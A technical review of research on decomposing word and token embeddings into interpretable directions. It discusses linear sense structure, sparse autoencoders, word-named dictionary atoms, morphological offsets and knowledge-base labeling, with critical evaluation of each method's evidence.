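The factors of *apple* suggest that a vector for an ambiguous word contains its separate meanings. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li et al., 2016) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. In its model, a hidden vector c, called the discourse, represents what a passage is about, and a word w with vector v_w appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). A language model uses the same formula at its output, with the final hidden state in place of c.

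They also assume that all n words in a short window share one discourse, and that discourses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Under some further approximations, there are two ways to estimate c:

- If only the word w is known, the expected discourse is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w, where I is the identity matrix.
- If all n words of the window are known, it is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors.

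Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain w must give the first. Rearranging this equation gives

v_w ≈ A × (the average of the word vectors in windows containing w),

where A is a matrix that is the same for every word.

Suppose *tie* occurs 100 times, 60 times meaning a drawn match and 40 times meaning a piece of clothing. The average over all 100 windows is 0.6 times the average over the sports windows plus 0.4 times the average over the clothing windows. Multiplying by A preserves this weighted sum. So the vector of *tie* is approximately 0.6 times the vector the sports sense would have as a separate word, plus 0.4 times the vector the clothing sense would have.

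Arora and colleagues tested this by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for it. In GloVe, the cosine between this vector and the predicted weighted sum of the two original vectors averaged 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when about 90% of the vocabulary had become ambiguous. This is strong evidence because the original vectors and the words' frequencies were known in advance.

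For real words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76. With three random vectors in 300 dimensions instead of the sense vectors, it would be about 0.1. Beating random vectors is weak evidence, though, since any text about a word should produce a vector fairly close to it. The test also chooses whatever weights fit best, so it does not check whether they match how often each sense occurs.

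### Atoms of discourse

The theorem alone is not enough to find a word's senses, because infinitely many sums give the vector of *tie*. Arora and colleagues solve this by building all word vectors from one shared set of vectors, which they call atoms of discourse. If there are far fewer atoms than words, the clothing sense of *tie* has to share an atom with *shoe* and *jacket*. They used K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word, and interpreted each atom by looking at its nearest words. One atom was closest to *instagram*, *twitter* and *facebook*, and another to *membrane* and *mitochondria*.

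The five atoms for *tie* had these nearest words:

- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *winning*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo*

The first four atoms are plausible, although two of them concern sport. The opera atom is an error, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong. They tried letting the cap vary with word frequency but found no improvement. A word with a single meaning can therefore also receive several atoms, so the number of atoms is not the number of senses. Almost all coefficients were positive even without a constraint, probably because a word's occurrences depend more on the topics under discussion than on those that are absent.

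To compare the method with human judgement, Arora and colleagues devised a test called the police lineup. It uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. For *bat*, one list includes *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*, and another includes *hitting*, *ball* and *cricket*. The program is given a word and 20 lists, of which three or four on average are correct, and must pick the correct ones. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Random choices would give about 18% and 20%. NNSE vectors scored 25 and 28 percentage points lower than Arora and colleagues' vectors.

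This was similar to the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers, though native speakers are a more natural standard for knowing a word's senses. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to separate all the senses in WordNet, the program also used the word's own vector, scoring each list by the sum of its similarity to the atom and its similarity to that vector. The test therefore shows that the atoms help to find senses, but not how much they contribute to the result.

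The theorem also does not apply directly to large language models. It describes vectors made by averaging over contexts, whereas a transformer's layers can work out which sense of a word is meant in a given text. The token embedding for *bank* only has to contain enough information for those layers to do so. It could store that information as a weighted sum of sense vectors, but the proof does not show that training must lead to that solution.

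### From word vectors to sparse autoencoders

Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to transformers' hidden states in 2021. They interpreted each atom by manually inspecting the tokens that activated it most strongly in a collection of texts, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025).

Most later work has used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which resemble SPINE but are usually much larger. An SAE computes its code as z = f(Wx + b) and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of atoms plus a constant. The function f sets negative values to zero or, in a TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest values. The rows of W act as probe vectors, which can point in different directions from the atoms. Training adjusts the probes and atoms together by gradient descent. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code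 for each new vector, but an SAE uses only one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Its code may therefore not be the best one its atoms allow.

Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing SAEs over older algorithms, which the Stanford AI Lab post quotes. SAEs scale to very large datasets, and a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model has no way to use. The first reason is now weaker, because the lab's faster version of K-SVD takes 8 minutes on language-model vectors, compared with an estimated 30 days for a simple implementation, and performs about as well as SAEs on all six measures of a standard benchmark. Scale also matters little for an embedding matrix, because a vocabulary is small compared with those datasets. The second reason is still relevant to embeddings, since the layers above the matrix have to be able to use them.

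A sparse dictionary can reconstruct its input well without containing the right atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known atoms. When some atoms were much more common than others, as concepts in text are, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true atoms, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. They mostly found the common atoms, because a rare atom contributes little to the total error. A concept that only a few tokens share would be harder to recover from an embedding matrix for the same reason.

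Ordinary SAEs trained on a real model's hidden states scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 for editing the model's behavior. SAEs whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored 0.87 and 0.73. These restricted atoms can still learn a good deal, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. The results show that the usual scores are a poor test of whether each atom points in the correct direction, but they don't show that random directions would do just as well.

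Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the hidden states of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with either trained or random weights. They had another language model describe when each atom was active, then tested whether the description predicted the atom's activity. In the largest model, the descriptions scored similarly for trained and random weights. Scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

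Even a random network gives every occurrence of *winter* the same starting vector, so an SAE can find an atom that responds to *winter*, and a description of that atom will be accurate. The atoms in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Since each row of an embedding matrix belongs to one token, a clear description is not enough to show that an atom represents a concept. The atom must also respond to different tokens that share a meaning or grammatical property.

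### Training on the embedding matrix itself

Researchers can produce as many hidden states as they like by running a model on more text. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. An embedding matrix has only one vector per vocabulary entry, or 50,304 in Pythia-70M, and more text doesn't add new ones. A dictionary can fit such a small dataset much more easily, so a good fit is weaker evidence that it has recovered concepts.

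If every token's embedding is its own atom, the dictionary needs no training and reconstructs every embedding with zero error and one nonzero coefficient, but it reveals nothing about what the tokens have in common. A smaller dictionary has to reuse atoms across tokens, so a good fit is stronger evidence of shared structure when there are fewer atoms relative to the number of tokens.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of two larger models. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B had 32,768 atoms for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or one atom for every four tokens, and explained 94.3% of the variance. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 16,384 atoms for about 256,000 tokens, or one for every sixteen, and explained 95.8%. Since the Gemma SAE fits slightly better with far fewer atoms per token, memorising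 individual tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the fit, although the two models also differ in their number of dimensions.

Such figures would be easier to interpret if the SAE were also trained on part of the vocabulary and tested on how well it reconstructs the rest, and trained separately on a random matrix the same size as the embedding matrix. Solinsky and Pakhomov estimate that a code with 32 active atoms could explain at most about 6% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with 512 dimensions. This estimate is too low, because keeping the 32 largest coordinates of each vector already captures about 32%, since those coordinates account for a disproportionate share of its squared length. The real embeddings still fit far better than that, but the correct baseline for a learned dictionary has to be measured by experiment.

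Solinsky and Pakhomov's better evidence comes from changing the embeddings and observing what the model does. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", and measured whether the model preferred singular or plural verbs next. They then replaced one SAE atom's value on *dogs* with its value on *dog*, or the reverse. A score of 1 means the change moved the verb preference all the way to that of the other opening.

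In Gemma, one atom had a much larger effect than the others. For sentences like the one above, lowering its value on plural nouns gave a score of 0.47, and raising it on singular nouns gave 0.25. In Llama, the corresponding scores for the strongest atom were 0.33 and 0.67. So a single direction in the static embeddings has a large effect on grammar several words later. This is much stronger evidence than a list of plural nouns, because it shows that the models use the direction. It does not show that an SAE is necessary to find it. The average embedding of plural nouns minus that of singular nouns might work equally well, and would be worth testing.

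Almost all the atoms that affected verbs were active for plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, was active for singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural, as linguists have proposed for human languages. But the SAE might produce this pattern regardless of how the models represent number. It adds the same constant vector to every reconstruction, so if singular nouns are more common in the vocabulary, the constant can account for them while an atom marks the plurals. This takes fewer nonzero coefficients than marking the singulars.

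The atoms also do not always match the concepts a person would choose. Pythia-70M had no single atom for *plural*. One atom was strongest for people and occupations (*women*, *farmers*), another for objects (*lamps*, *screws*), and a third for religion and the arts (*poems*, *saints*), so each mixes grammar with topic. A reader has to check several atoms to tell whether a token is plural, whereas in Gemma and Llama one atom is mostly enough.

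An SAE trained on Pythia's unembedding matrix learned an atom for plural verbs. Its closest tokens included *are*, *have* and *seem*, as well as the French *sont*, the Portuguese *são* and the Italian *hanno*. These tokens are spelled very differently and have little in common apart from their grammar, so the atom represents more than a single token or a shared piece of spelling.

A much simpler method can come close to an SAE on some tasks. Nalagatla and colleagues built a list of 16,000 concepts from a Gemma model's unembedding matrix without any training, defining each concept by a pattern of plus and minus signs. They classified documents using a small number of these concepts and compared the results with those of SAEs trained on the model's hidden states. The method kept 92–100% of the SAEs' above-chance accuracy, and matched the SAEs when both could use 50 concepts. It does not rebuild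 the embeddings as sums, so it cannot replace a dictionary. But its results show that success at recognising topics is weak evidence that sparse coding has found the right atoms.

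## Can ordinary word vectors serve as the concept basis?

Someone has to name each learned atom by looking at the words whose decompositions include it. If every atom is instead the vector of an ordinary word, such as *nitrogen* or *magic*, it already has a name. Someone still has to check whether the coefficient of *nitrogen* measures what a reader would expect from that name.

### Choosing the atoms

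In *Word Equations*, Adly Templeton tried this on 300-dimensional fastText vectors for the 30,000 most frequent words. Templeton first removed capitalised words, words missing from a standard English vocabulary, and everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives. That left about 11,000 candidates. A greedy procedure then picked 3,000 of them one at a time, each time taking the candidate x with the highest value of

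Σ (x · v) × (1 − cosine of v with its closest atom so far), summed over the 30,000 words v.

A candidate scores well if it resembles many words that the existing atoms don't yet cover. (The formula printed in the paper uses the most distant atom, but the accompanying description calls for the closest, which makes more sense.)

Grammar needed separate treatment. In early trials, each word atom carried some grammar along with its meaning, so information such as tense ended up scattered over many coefficients. Templeton therefore built 11 grammatical atoms:

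- the average vectors of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, proper nouns and numbers
- the average vector of capitalised words
- the average differences between singular and plural nouns, present and past tense, and present tense and participle, from about 50 word pairs each
- the first principal component, called C0, which is high for words such as *the* that occur in every context

The Gram-Schmidt process makes these 11 atoms orthogonal by subtracting from each one its overlap with the earlier ones. Templeton also subtracted the grammatical directions from the 3,000 word atoms, which shortened none of them by more than half, and then rescaled the word atoms to length 1.

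To encode a word, the method sets the coefficient of each of these orthogonal grammatical atoms to the atom's dot product with the word's vector. It then subtracts this grammatical part from the vector and applies sparse coding with an L1 penalty to the rest, solving only for the coefficients because the atoms are fixed. With a penalty weight of 0.35, a word has about 20 nonzero coefficients.

### Reading the equations

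Templeton printed the equations of 25 randomly chosen words. The word part of the one for *carbon* is

0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + 0.092 aluminum + 0.073 greenhouse + 0.046 forestry + 0.017 sink.

In the decomposition of *carbon*, a reader can recognise carbon the element, carbon in fuel and carbon in the climate debate. The other 11 terms are grammatical and harder to trust. *Carbon* is a noun, but its noun coefficient is −0.21 and its adjective coefficient is +0.16. The Gram-Schmidt step may be responsible, because it removes from the noun atom any part of the noun average that earlier atoms share. Templeton concedes that the attempt to separate grammar from meaning did not entirely succeed.

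Some equations read like definitions. *Heroine* is 0.66 hero + 0.35 protagonist + 0.14 actress + 0.13 girl, plus smaller terms. Others reflect topics in the training text, such as *Coulson*, whose largest term is 0.85 hacking, presumably because of the British editor convicted in the phone-hacking scandal. A few terms look like noise, such as 0.23 tractor in *tornado* and −0.25 papal in *autistic*. *Structure* is 0.91 structures, which is accurate but uninformative.

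The equations for the 3,000 atoms themselves would be even less informative. Once the grammatical part is removed, the vector of *nitrogen* points exactly along the *nitrogen* atom, so its simplest code is that atom alone.

### How much the codes keep

Templeton tested the codes on analogies, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and sorting questions by answer type. In this table, each "rebuilt" vector is the weighted sum of atoms that its code describes.

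| Vectors | Nonzero values per word | Analogies | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fastText | 300 | 88% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Codes, penalty 0.1 | 127 | 50% | 87.5% | 86.2% |
| Rebuilt, penalty 0.1 | 300 | 83% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Codes, penalty 0.35 | 20 | 20% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Rebuilt, penalty 0.35 | 300 | 33% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

The codes short enough to read lose most of the analogies. Much of that loss is reconstruction error, since even the vectors rebuilt from them reach only 33%. Using words as atoms is not the main cause, because at equal sparsity they gave only slightly more error than the learned dictionary of Faruqui and colleagues.

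On the two classification tasks, the codes match or beat the original vectors, apart from a 0.2-point loss on questions. The gain more likely comes from extra coordinates than from extra information. The classifier is a logistic regression on the summed codes of a text, so it has about 3,000 coordinates instead of 300. The codes can't contain more information than the vectors they came from, and the rebuilt vectors do worse than the originals on both tasks.

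The classifier is also easy to inspect. Its largest weights for film reviews were negative for *dreadful*, *horrible* and *dull* and positive for *fabulous*. The first puzzling one, in 24th place, was a positive weight for *shall*. The words with the highest coefficients on the *shall* atom were *henceforth*, *herein*, *hereafter*, *thereof* and *hereby*, so the atom measured a formal, old-fashioned tone. The label correctly identified the word the atom came from, but a reader would still need to see the top words to understand the atom.

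In the word intrusion test, human judges picked out the intruder 31% of the time for the original dimensions, 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' learned atoms, and 80% for the word atoms. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of atoms overlap, so word atoms were not clearly more coherent than learned ones. When the judges were also shown the word atom's name, they scored 84%, significantly higher than for the learned atoms. But they saw no names for the learned atoms, and even labeling each one with its top word might have raised that score too.

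Besides reconstruction error, Templeton considers it a serious drawback that similar vectors can receive very different codes. This is clearest for the atoms themselves, since each is encoded by itself. *Pitcher* and *pitchers* are both atoms, so the word parts of their codes have no nonzero coefficient in common. Someone who compares words by their codes would miss that these two are nearly the same word. When the method encodes *hitter*, it splits the weight between them, giving each a coefficient of 0.17.

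### Word forms as a base plus an offset

Templeton's plural and tense atoms are average differences between word pairs. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) used the same kind of vector inside pretrained language models, where it can replace rows of the embedding matrix. They counted 24,600 whole English words in GPT-4's tokenizer. Many are forms of the same word, such as *walk*, *Walk*, *walking* and *walked*, and merging these leaves 14,300 base words.

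They took pairs of base and changed forms from UniMorph, a database of word forms, and averaged the differences between their embeddings. Adding the average for the past tense to the embedding of *walk* should give roughly the embedding of *walked*. They computed separate averages for the unembedding vectors in the same way.

To check how a model interprets such a sum, they used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt and lets the model write out the word it represents. They tried the sum itself and also the hidden states it produced in the first ten layers, counting a success if any of the ten gave the right word. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

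| Change | Single tokens: sum itself | Single tokens: first ten layers | Words split into several tokens: sum itself | Words split into several tokens: first ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Derivation (*walkable*) | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

The words that the tokenizer splits are the better test, because the averages come from the single-token words. That overlap hardly matters for 800 plurals, but it does for rare endings such as *-ic*, which scored 100% on two single tokens and 4% on about 400 split words. Still, the model never received any of the split words as one vector in training, so 30% for plurals is striking. Reif and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B in English, ALLaM-7B in Arabic, and EuroLLM-9B in German, Russian and Spanish. Results varied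 widely between languages. The sums worked for 79% of single-token Spanish adjectives and 60% of split ones, but for 21% of single-token German adjectives and 7% of split ones.

They then ran whole models on these sums, excluding derivations and any word that had failed the Patchscopes test. They fine-tuned only the offsets on about 5 million tokens of text to imitate the original model. This removed about 10,000 tokens each from Llama and OLMo and 7,800 from Qwen. Llama's average over nine benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, Qwen's from 64.7 to 63.4, and OLMo's from 65.6 to 63.2.

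The averages don't show that all three models lost between 3.6 and 9.3 points on TriviaQA and SQuAD, where the model has to write the exact answer. Llama's largest gains came on shortened versions of two benchmarks, where chance affects the scores more. Reif and colleagues suspect that the last layers still act to separate *walk* from *walked* as whole words, and that more fine-tuning would help.

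If a model forms the output vector for *walked* by adding a shared past-tense offset to the vector for *walk*, the logit of *walked* is the final hidden state's dot product with *walk* plus its dot product with the offset. In any given context, the logit of *walked* minus that of *walk* therefore equals the logit of *jumped* minus that of *jump*. A model with separate vectors for all four words can give the past tense the higher logit for one verb and the present tense the higher logit for the other in the same context.

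How well the sums work also depends on the vocabulary. Across 13 models, offsets were more consistent when the vocabulary had 8,000–10,000 English words, as in Llama 2 and Mistral, than when it had around 40,000, as in Gemma 2 9B. Reif and colleagues conclude that a large vocabulary lets a model memorise each form separately. The models also differ in many other ways, but if this explanation is right, the newer and larger vocabularies are less suited to this decomposition.

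In the July 2026 version of *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) report freeing 10–40% of vocabulary slots by training small additional modules and by also using the method in pretraining. However, the decomposition covers only the form of a word and leaves *walk* itself as a single unexplained vector.

Similar arithmetic works in hidden states once a word's form is separated from its meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed Llama-2-7b's hidden states with the weights of attention heads that copy literal tokens, and obtained *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. When they used the weights of heads that copy meanings instead, *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* gave *Beijing*, and accuracy on such analogies rose from 47% to 80%.

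### Why averages give the best factors

*Walked* combines two factors, a verb and a tense. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, study when vectors for such combinations can be written as

u(verb, tense) = u₀ + u(verb) + u(tense).

The equation holds exactly if and only if changing the tense adds the same vector for every verb. Adding any vector to all the verb vectors and subtracting it from all the tense vectors leaves their sums unchanged. Requiring the verb vectors to sum to zero, and the tense vectors to do the same, makes the factors unique.

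Real embeddings are never exactly additive, so we look for the additive vectors closest to them in total squared distance. Trager and colleagues prove that these can be found by plain averaging, without optimisation. If every verb occurs in every tense, u₀ is the average of all the vectors. The factor for *walk* is the average of all forms of *walk*, minus u₀, and the factor for the past tense is the average of all past forms, minus u₀. The same averages are best under any inner product, so switching to the causal inner product would not change them.

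In a made-up example of how this relates to *Vocab Diet*, the offset from *walk* to *walked* is (0, 2) and the offset from *jump* to *jumped* is (1, 2), so the average offset is (0.5, 2).

| Word | True vector | Base word plus average offset | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *walk* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0) |
| *walked* | (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (1.25, 2) |
| *jump* | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4.25, 0) |
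| *jumped* | (5, 2) | (4.5, 2) | (4.75, 2) |

The past and present factors in the best fit also differ by (0.5, 2), so both methods find the same offset. *Vocab Diet* keeps the base words exact and puts all the error on the changed forms. Its total squared error here is 0.5, twice the minimum of 0.25. That tradeoff seems sensible for a running model, because base words are usually more common than their other forms.

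Trager and colleagues call their factor vectors "ideal words", which differ from the vectors of actual words. Their experiments use the text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In *a green house*, *green* can take on some of the meaning of *greenhouse*. The ideal word for green averages over green houses, green bikes and other green things, which keeps mostly the color. When they used ideal words to label photographs with both an object and an attribute, accuracy was 11.5% on one dataset and 10.8% on another, compared with 10.0% and 8.4% for the embeddings of captions naming the object or attribute alone. The gains are small, but they suggest that a word's vector is not the best available vector for the concept it names.

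An experiment on hidden states points to the same conclusion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B with as many atoms as the vocabulary has tokens. Reconstruction got worse when they fixed the atoms to the exact token embeddings, but stayed about as good as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder when they only pulled each atom towards its nearest token embedding during training. In all but the last layer of GPT-2, about 90% of the atoms ended with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some token embedding and were named after that token. Since training rewarded this closeness, the result shows that such names are easy to obtain. The paper offers only case studies to test whether the names describe what the atoms do.

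### When the obvious name is missing

The largest test of word-named atoms so far concerns images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) writes an image's vector as a weighted sum of text vectors, which is possible because CLIP places images and text in the same space. The dictionary holds the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from image captions. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.9, as well as phrases whose vectors were too similar to the average of their two words' vectors.

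Image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image from the images and the average concept from the atoms. Like SPINE, it then computes a sparse code with no negative coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues found that even the vectors for opposite concepts are not negatives of each other in CLIP. They recommend 10–30 atoms per image.

SpLiCE assumes that concepts combine additively in CLIP's vectors. As a rough check, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two images into one and fitted the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. The weights were close to one half each, and the fitted sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the combined image's actual vector. SpLiCE's reconstructions classified images almost as accurately as the original vectors, although their cosine similarity with the originals was low. Bhalla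 and colleagues take this to mean that the codes keep semantic information and discard the rest. But as with learned dictionaries, good accuracy doesn't show that each coefficient measures the concept it is named after.

In *ConceptBasis*, which proposes a different way to obtain concept directions, Zhou and Gerych (2026) tested whether SpLiCE's atoms are active on images that show the concepts they are named after. They used 3,982 photographs of objects and 174 concepts whose names also occur in SpLiCE's dictionary. A multimodal language model had labelled which concepts apply to each photograph. SpLiCE used 13.5 atoms per image on average. When an image showed a concept, the atom with exactly that name had a coefficient of zero 92.7% of the time, averaged over concepts. For 41 of the 174 concepts, the coefficient was zero for every image that showed the concept. Ranking images by the coefficient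 gave an average AUC of 0.536, where 0.5 is chance.

For a photograph of a tiger, the *tiger* atom was active but *animal* was zero. Similarly, *fruit* was zero for a strawberry, and *electronic* was zero for a stereo. This can happen even when an image aligns strongly with the broader concept. If *animal* is (1, 0), *tiger* is (0.8, 0.6), and the image is (1.6, 1.2), the image's dot product with *animal* is 1.6. But twice the *tiger* atom already reconstructs the image exactly, so adding *animal* would only increase the penalty. A reader could easily mistake the zero for the absence of an animal, when it means that the *tiger* atom already accounts for the image's *animal* component.

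The test's choice of concepts puts SpLiCE at a disadvantage. Zhou and Gerych built their concept list from properties shared by several kinds of object and left out the names of the objects, so the list favors broad terms that a more specific atom can replace. The labels may also contain errors. Reporting the plain dot product with each named atom would have shown how many failures come from the sparse code and how many from a text vector that fits the images poorly.

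*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) raises two further objections. SpLiCE fits each image separately, so nothing makes it use the same concepts for similar images. And because image and text vectors have different geometries, a sum of text vectors can't fully rebuild an image vector. Only the first objection applies when the vocabulary's atoms come from the same matrix as the vectors they rebuild.

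One atom can substitute for another whenever the atoms overlap and using them is penalized, and word vectors overlap a lot. For example, *chemical* is one of Templeton's atoms, since it appears in the equation for *environmental*, but the equation for *carbon* omits it and gives most of the weight to *nitrogen*. Removing near-duplicates does not prevent this substitution, because a broad term and a specific one can overlap considerably with a cosine below 0.9.

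How often this happens in text embeddings is unknown. The 92.7% figure can't be assumed to apply, because it was measured on images with one dictionary and one penalty. A simple way to find out would be to take every word whose broader term is also an atom, record whether that atom's coefficient is above zero, and compare the result with the dot product.

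## Can a knowledge base supply and name the dimensions?

A knowledge base is a human-made record of concepts, the words that belong to them and the relations between them. Researchers have used knowledge bases to name dimensions found by another method, to map vectors to a list of categories, and to define the dimensions themselves. When researchers only name dimensions this way, they take nothing but the labels from the knowledge base. When they use it to define the dimensions, the list of concepts is fixed before anyone looks at the embeddings.

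### Naming learned atoms

ConceptNet is a large collection of everyday facts, each linking two words or phrases by a labelled relation, such as *lemon*, HasProperty, *sour*. Balogh, Berend and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, used it to label the atoms of sparse dictionaries for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They compared three dictionaries of 1,000 atoms each: one from sparse coding, one made of k-means cluster centres, and one made of actual word vectors picked greedily to be nearly orthogonal. All the codes were non-negative.

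To label an atom b, they compare the words that use it (those with a nonzero coefficient) with the words that ConceptNet links to a concept c. The matching score is

NPPMI(c, b) = max(0, ln[P(c, b) / (P(c) P(b))] / −ln P(c, b)),

where P(c) is the share of words linked to the concept, P(b) the share that use the atom, and P(c, b) the share that do both. The score is 0 if the overlap is no larger than chance and 1 if the two sets of words are identical. Suppose that 2,500 of 50,000 words use an atom, 100 words belong to a concept, and 40 words do both. Chance would give an overlap of 5, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 8 and the score is 2.08 / 7.13 = 0.29.

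Each atom takes its highest-scoring concept, plus any concepts that ConceptNet uses for nearly the same words, for about 2.5 labels per atom. One concept can label several atoms. An atom gets no label if every concept scores 0. Balogh and colleagues plot the share of labelled atoms but don't give the numbers. They report that the k-means dictionary had far fewer labelled atoms than the other two.

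They checked the labels for precision and recall. For precision, they took the 50 words with the highest coefficients on each atom and looked up whether ConceptNet links them to the atom's label, counting unlabelled atoms as 0. For recall, they hid 40% of each concept's words before assigning labels, then counted how many of the hidden words use the atom labelled with that concept.

| Dictionary | Atoms used per word | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Hidden words that use any atom with the right label |
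|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 53 | 0.105 | 50% |
| k-means centres | 19 | 0.072 | 45% |
| Near-orthogonal word vectors | 60 | 0.117 | 50% |

A harmonic mean is never smaller than the lower of its two numbers, so at least one of precision and recall was below 0.12 in every dictionary. Missing links in ConceptNet explain some of these low scores. The top words of one atom labelled *car* were *tesla*, *roadster*, *musk*, *electric* and *volt*, and a good match like *tesla* counts as an error if ConceptNet lacks the link. The higher figure in the last column, 50%, depends on how many words use each atom. When Balogh and colleagues weakened the sparsity penalty, so that a word used 187 atoms instead of 53, recall rose and precision fell. An atom that more words use will include more hidden words whatever its label, so these figures need a comparison with shuffled labels.

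In a second test, which did include a comparison, Balogh and colleagues measured how many steps in ConceptNet separate each atom's ten top words from one another, and did the same for ten random words that don't use the atom. The top words were closer together for 657 of the 1,000 atoms from sparse coding, 667 of the k-means centres and 731 of the near-orthogonal word vectors. If the atoms meant nothing, each figure would be around 500. One atom's top words were Chinese place names, an average of 1.84 steps apart, against 3.40 for the random words. Another atom's top words relate to wine and include *riesling*, *merlot* and *fruity*. Other top words have no obvious connection, such as *contiguity*, *plume*, *maghreb* and *tchaikovsky*, which share an atom.

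The procedure will label an atom wrongly if a neighbouring concept scores higher than the right one. The sparse coding atom labelled *greek mythology* had the top words *porgy*, *tchaikovsky*, *bluebeard*, *falstaff* and *ariadne*, which belong to opera. The score ignores the size of the coefficients, so it reflects all the words that use an atom, possibly thousands, while a reader judges the label by the top few.

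### Mapping vectors to WordNet's broad categories

WordNet sorts all its word meanings into 45 broad categories, such as noun.food and verb.motion. Ficsor and Berend (2021), in *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, convert contextual vectors into 45 numbers, one per category. They adapted the method from *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, which applied it to static GloVe vectors and 110 hand-made categories. It has these steps:

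1. Run sentences with annotated word meanings through a model such as BERT, and average each word's hidden states over the last four layers.
2. Convert the vectors into sparse codes over 3,000 learned atoms (optional).
3. Whiten the result.
4. For every dimension and every category, measure how far the values of the category's words differ from those of all other words.
5. Rescale these distances so that they add up to 1 for each category, and give each one a plus or minus sign, depending on whether the category's words have the higher or the lower average.
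6. Multiply a new word's whitened vector by the resulting table of weights, and adjust for how common each category is.

The largest of the 45 numbers is the predicted category. The measure in step 4 is the Hellinger distance. If the category's words have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ on a dimension, the other words have μ₂ and σ₂, and both follow bell curves, it equals

√(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))).

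The distance is 0 for identical distributions and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears. With both standard deviations at 1, means that differ by 1 give a distance of 0.34, and means that differ by 2 give 0.63. The distance also depends on differences in spread, which is a weakness here. Two distributions with almost the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have a distance of 0.47. That dimension would get more weight than one whose means differ by one standard deviation, even though its sign depends on a negligible difference in means.

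These are the accuracies for BERT and for SenseBERT, a variant that already learned WordNet's categories in pretraining:

| Method | Input dimensions | BERT Base | SenseBERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, then logistic regression | 45 | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| Category map on the original vectors | 768 | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| Category map on sparse codes | 3,000 | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression on the original vectors | 768 | 74.0% | 79.5% |

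Ficsor and Berend conclude that 45 readable numbers keep most of the information about a word's category, and that sparse coding makes that information easier to recover. Across the models they tried, the map on sparse codes was 2 to 8 points less accurate than logistic regression on the full vectors. Logistic regression also computes one score per category, so its scores could serve as 45 named coordinates with higher accuracy, although Ficsor and Berend treat it as unreadable because its inputs have no names. In both cases the names come from the annotated training data, so the accuracy shows that the vectors contain the categories, but not that the model organises words by them.

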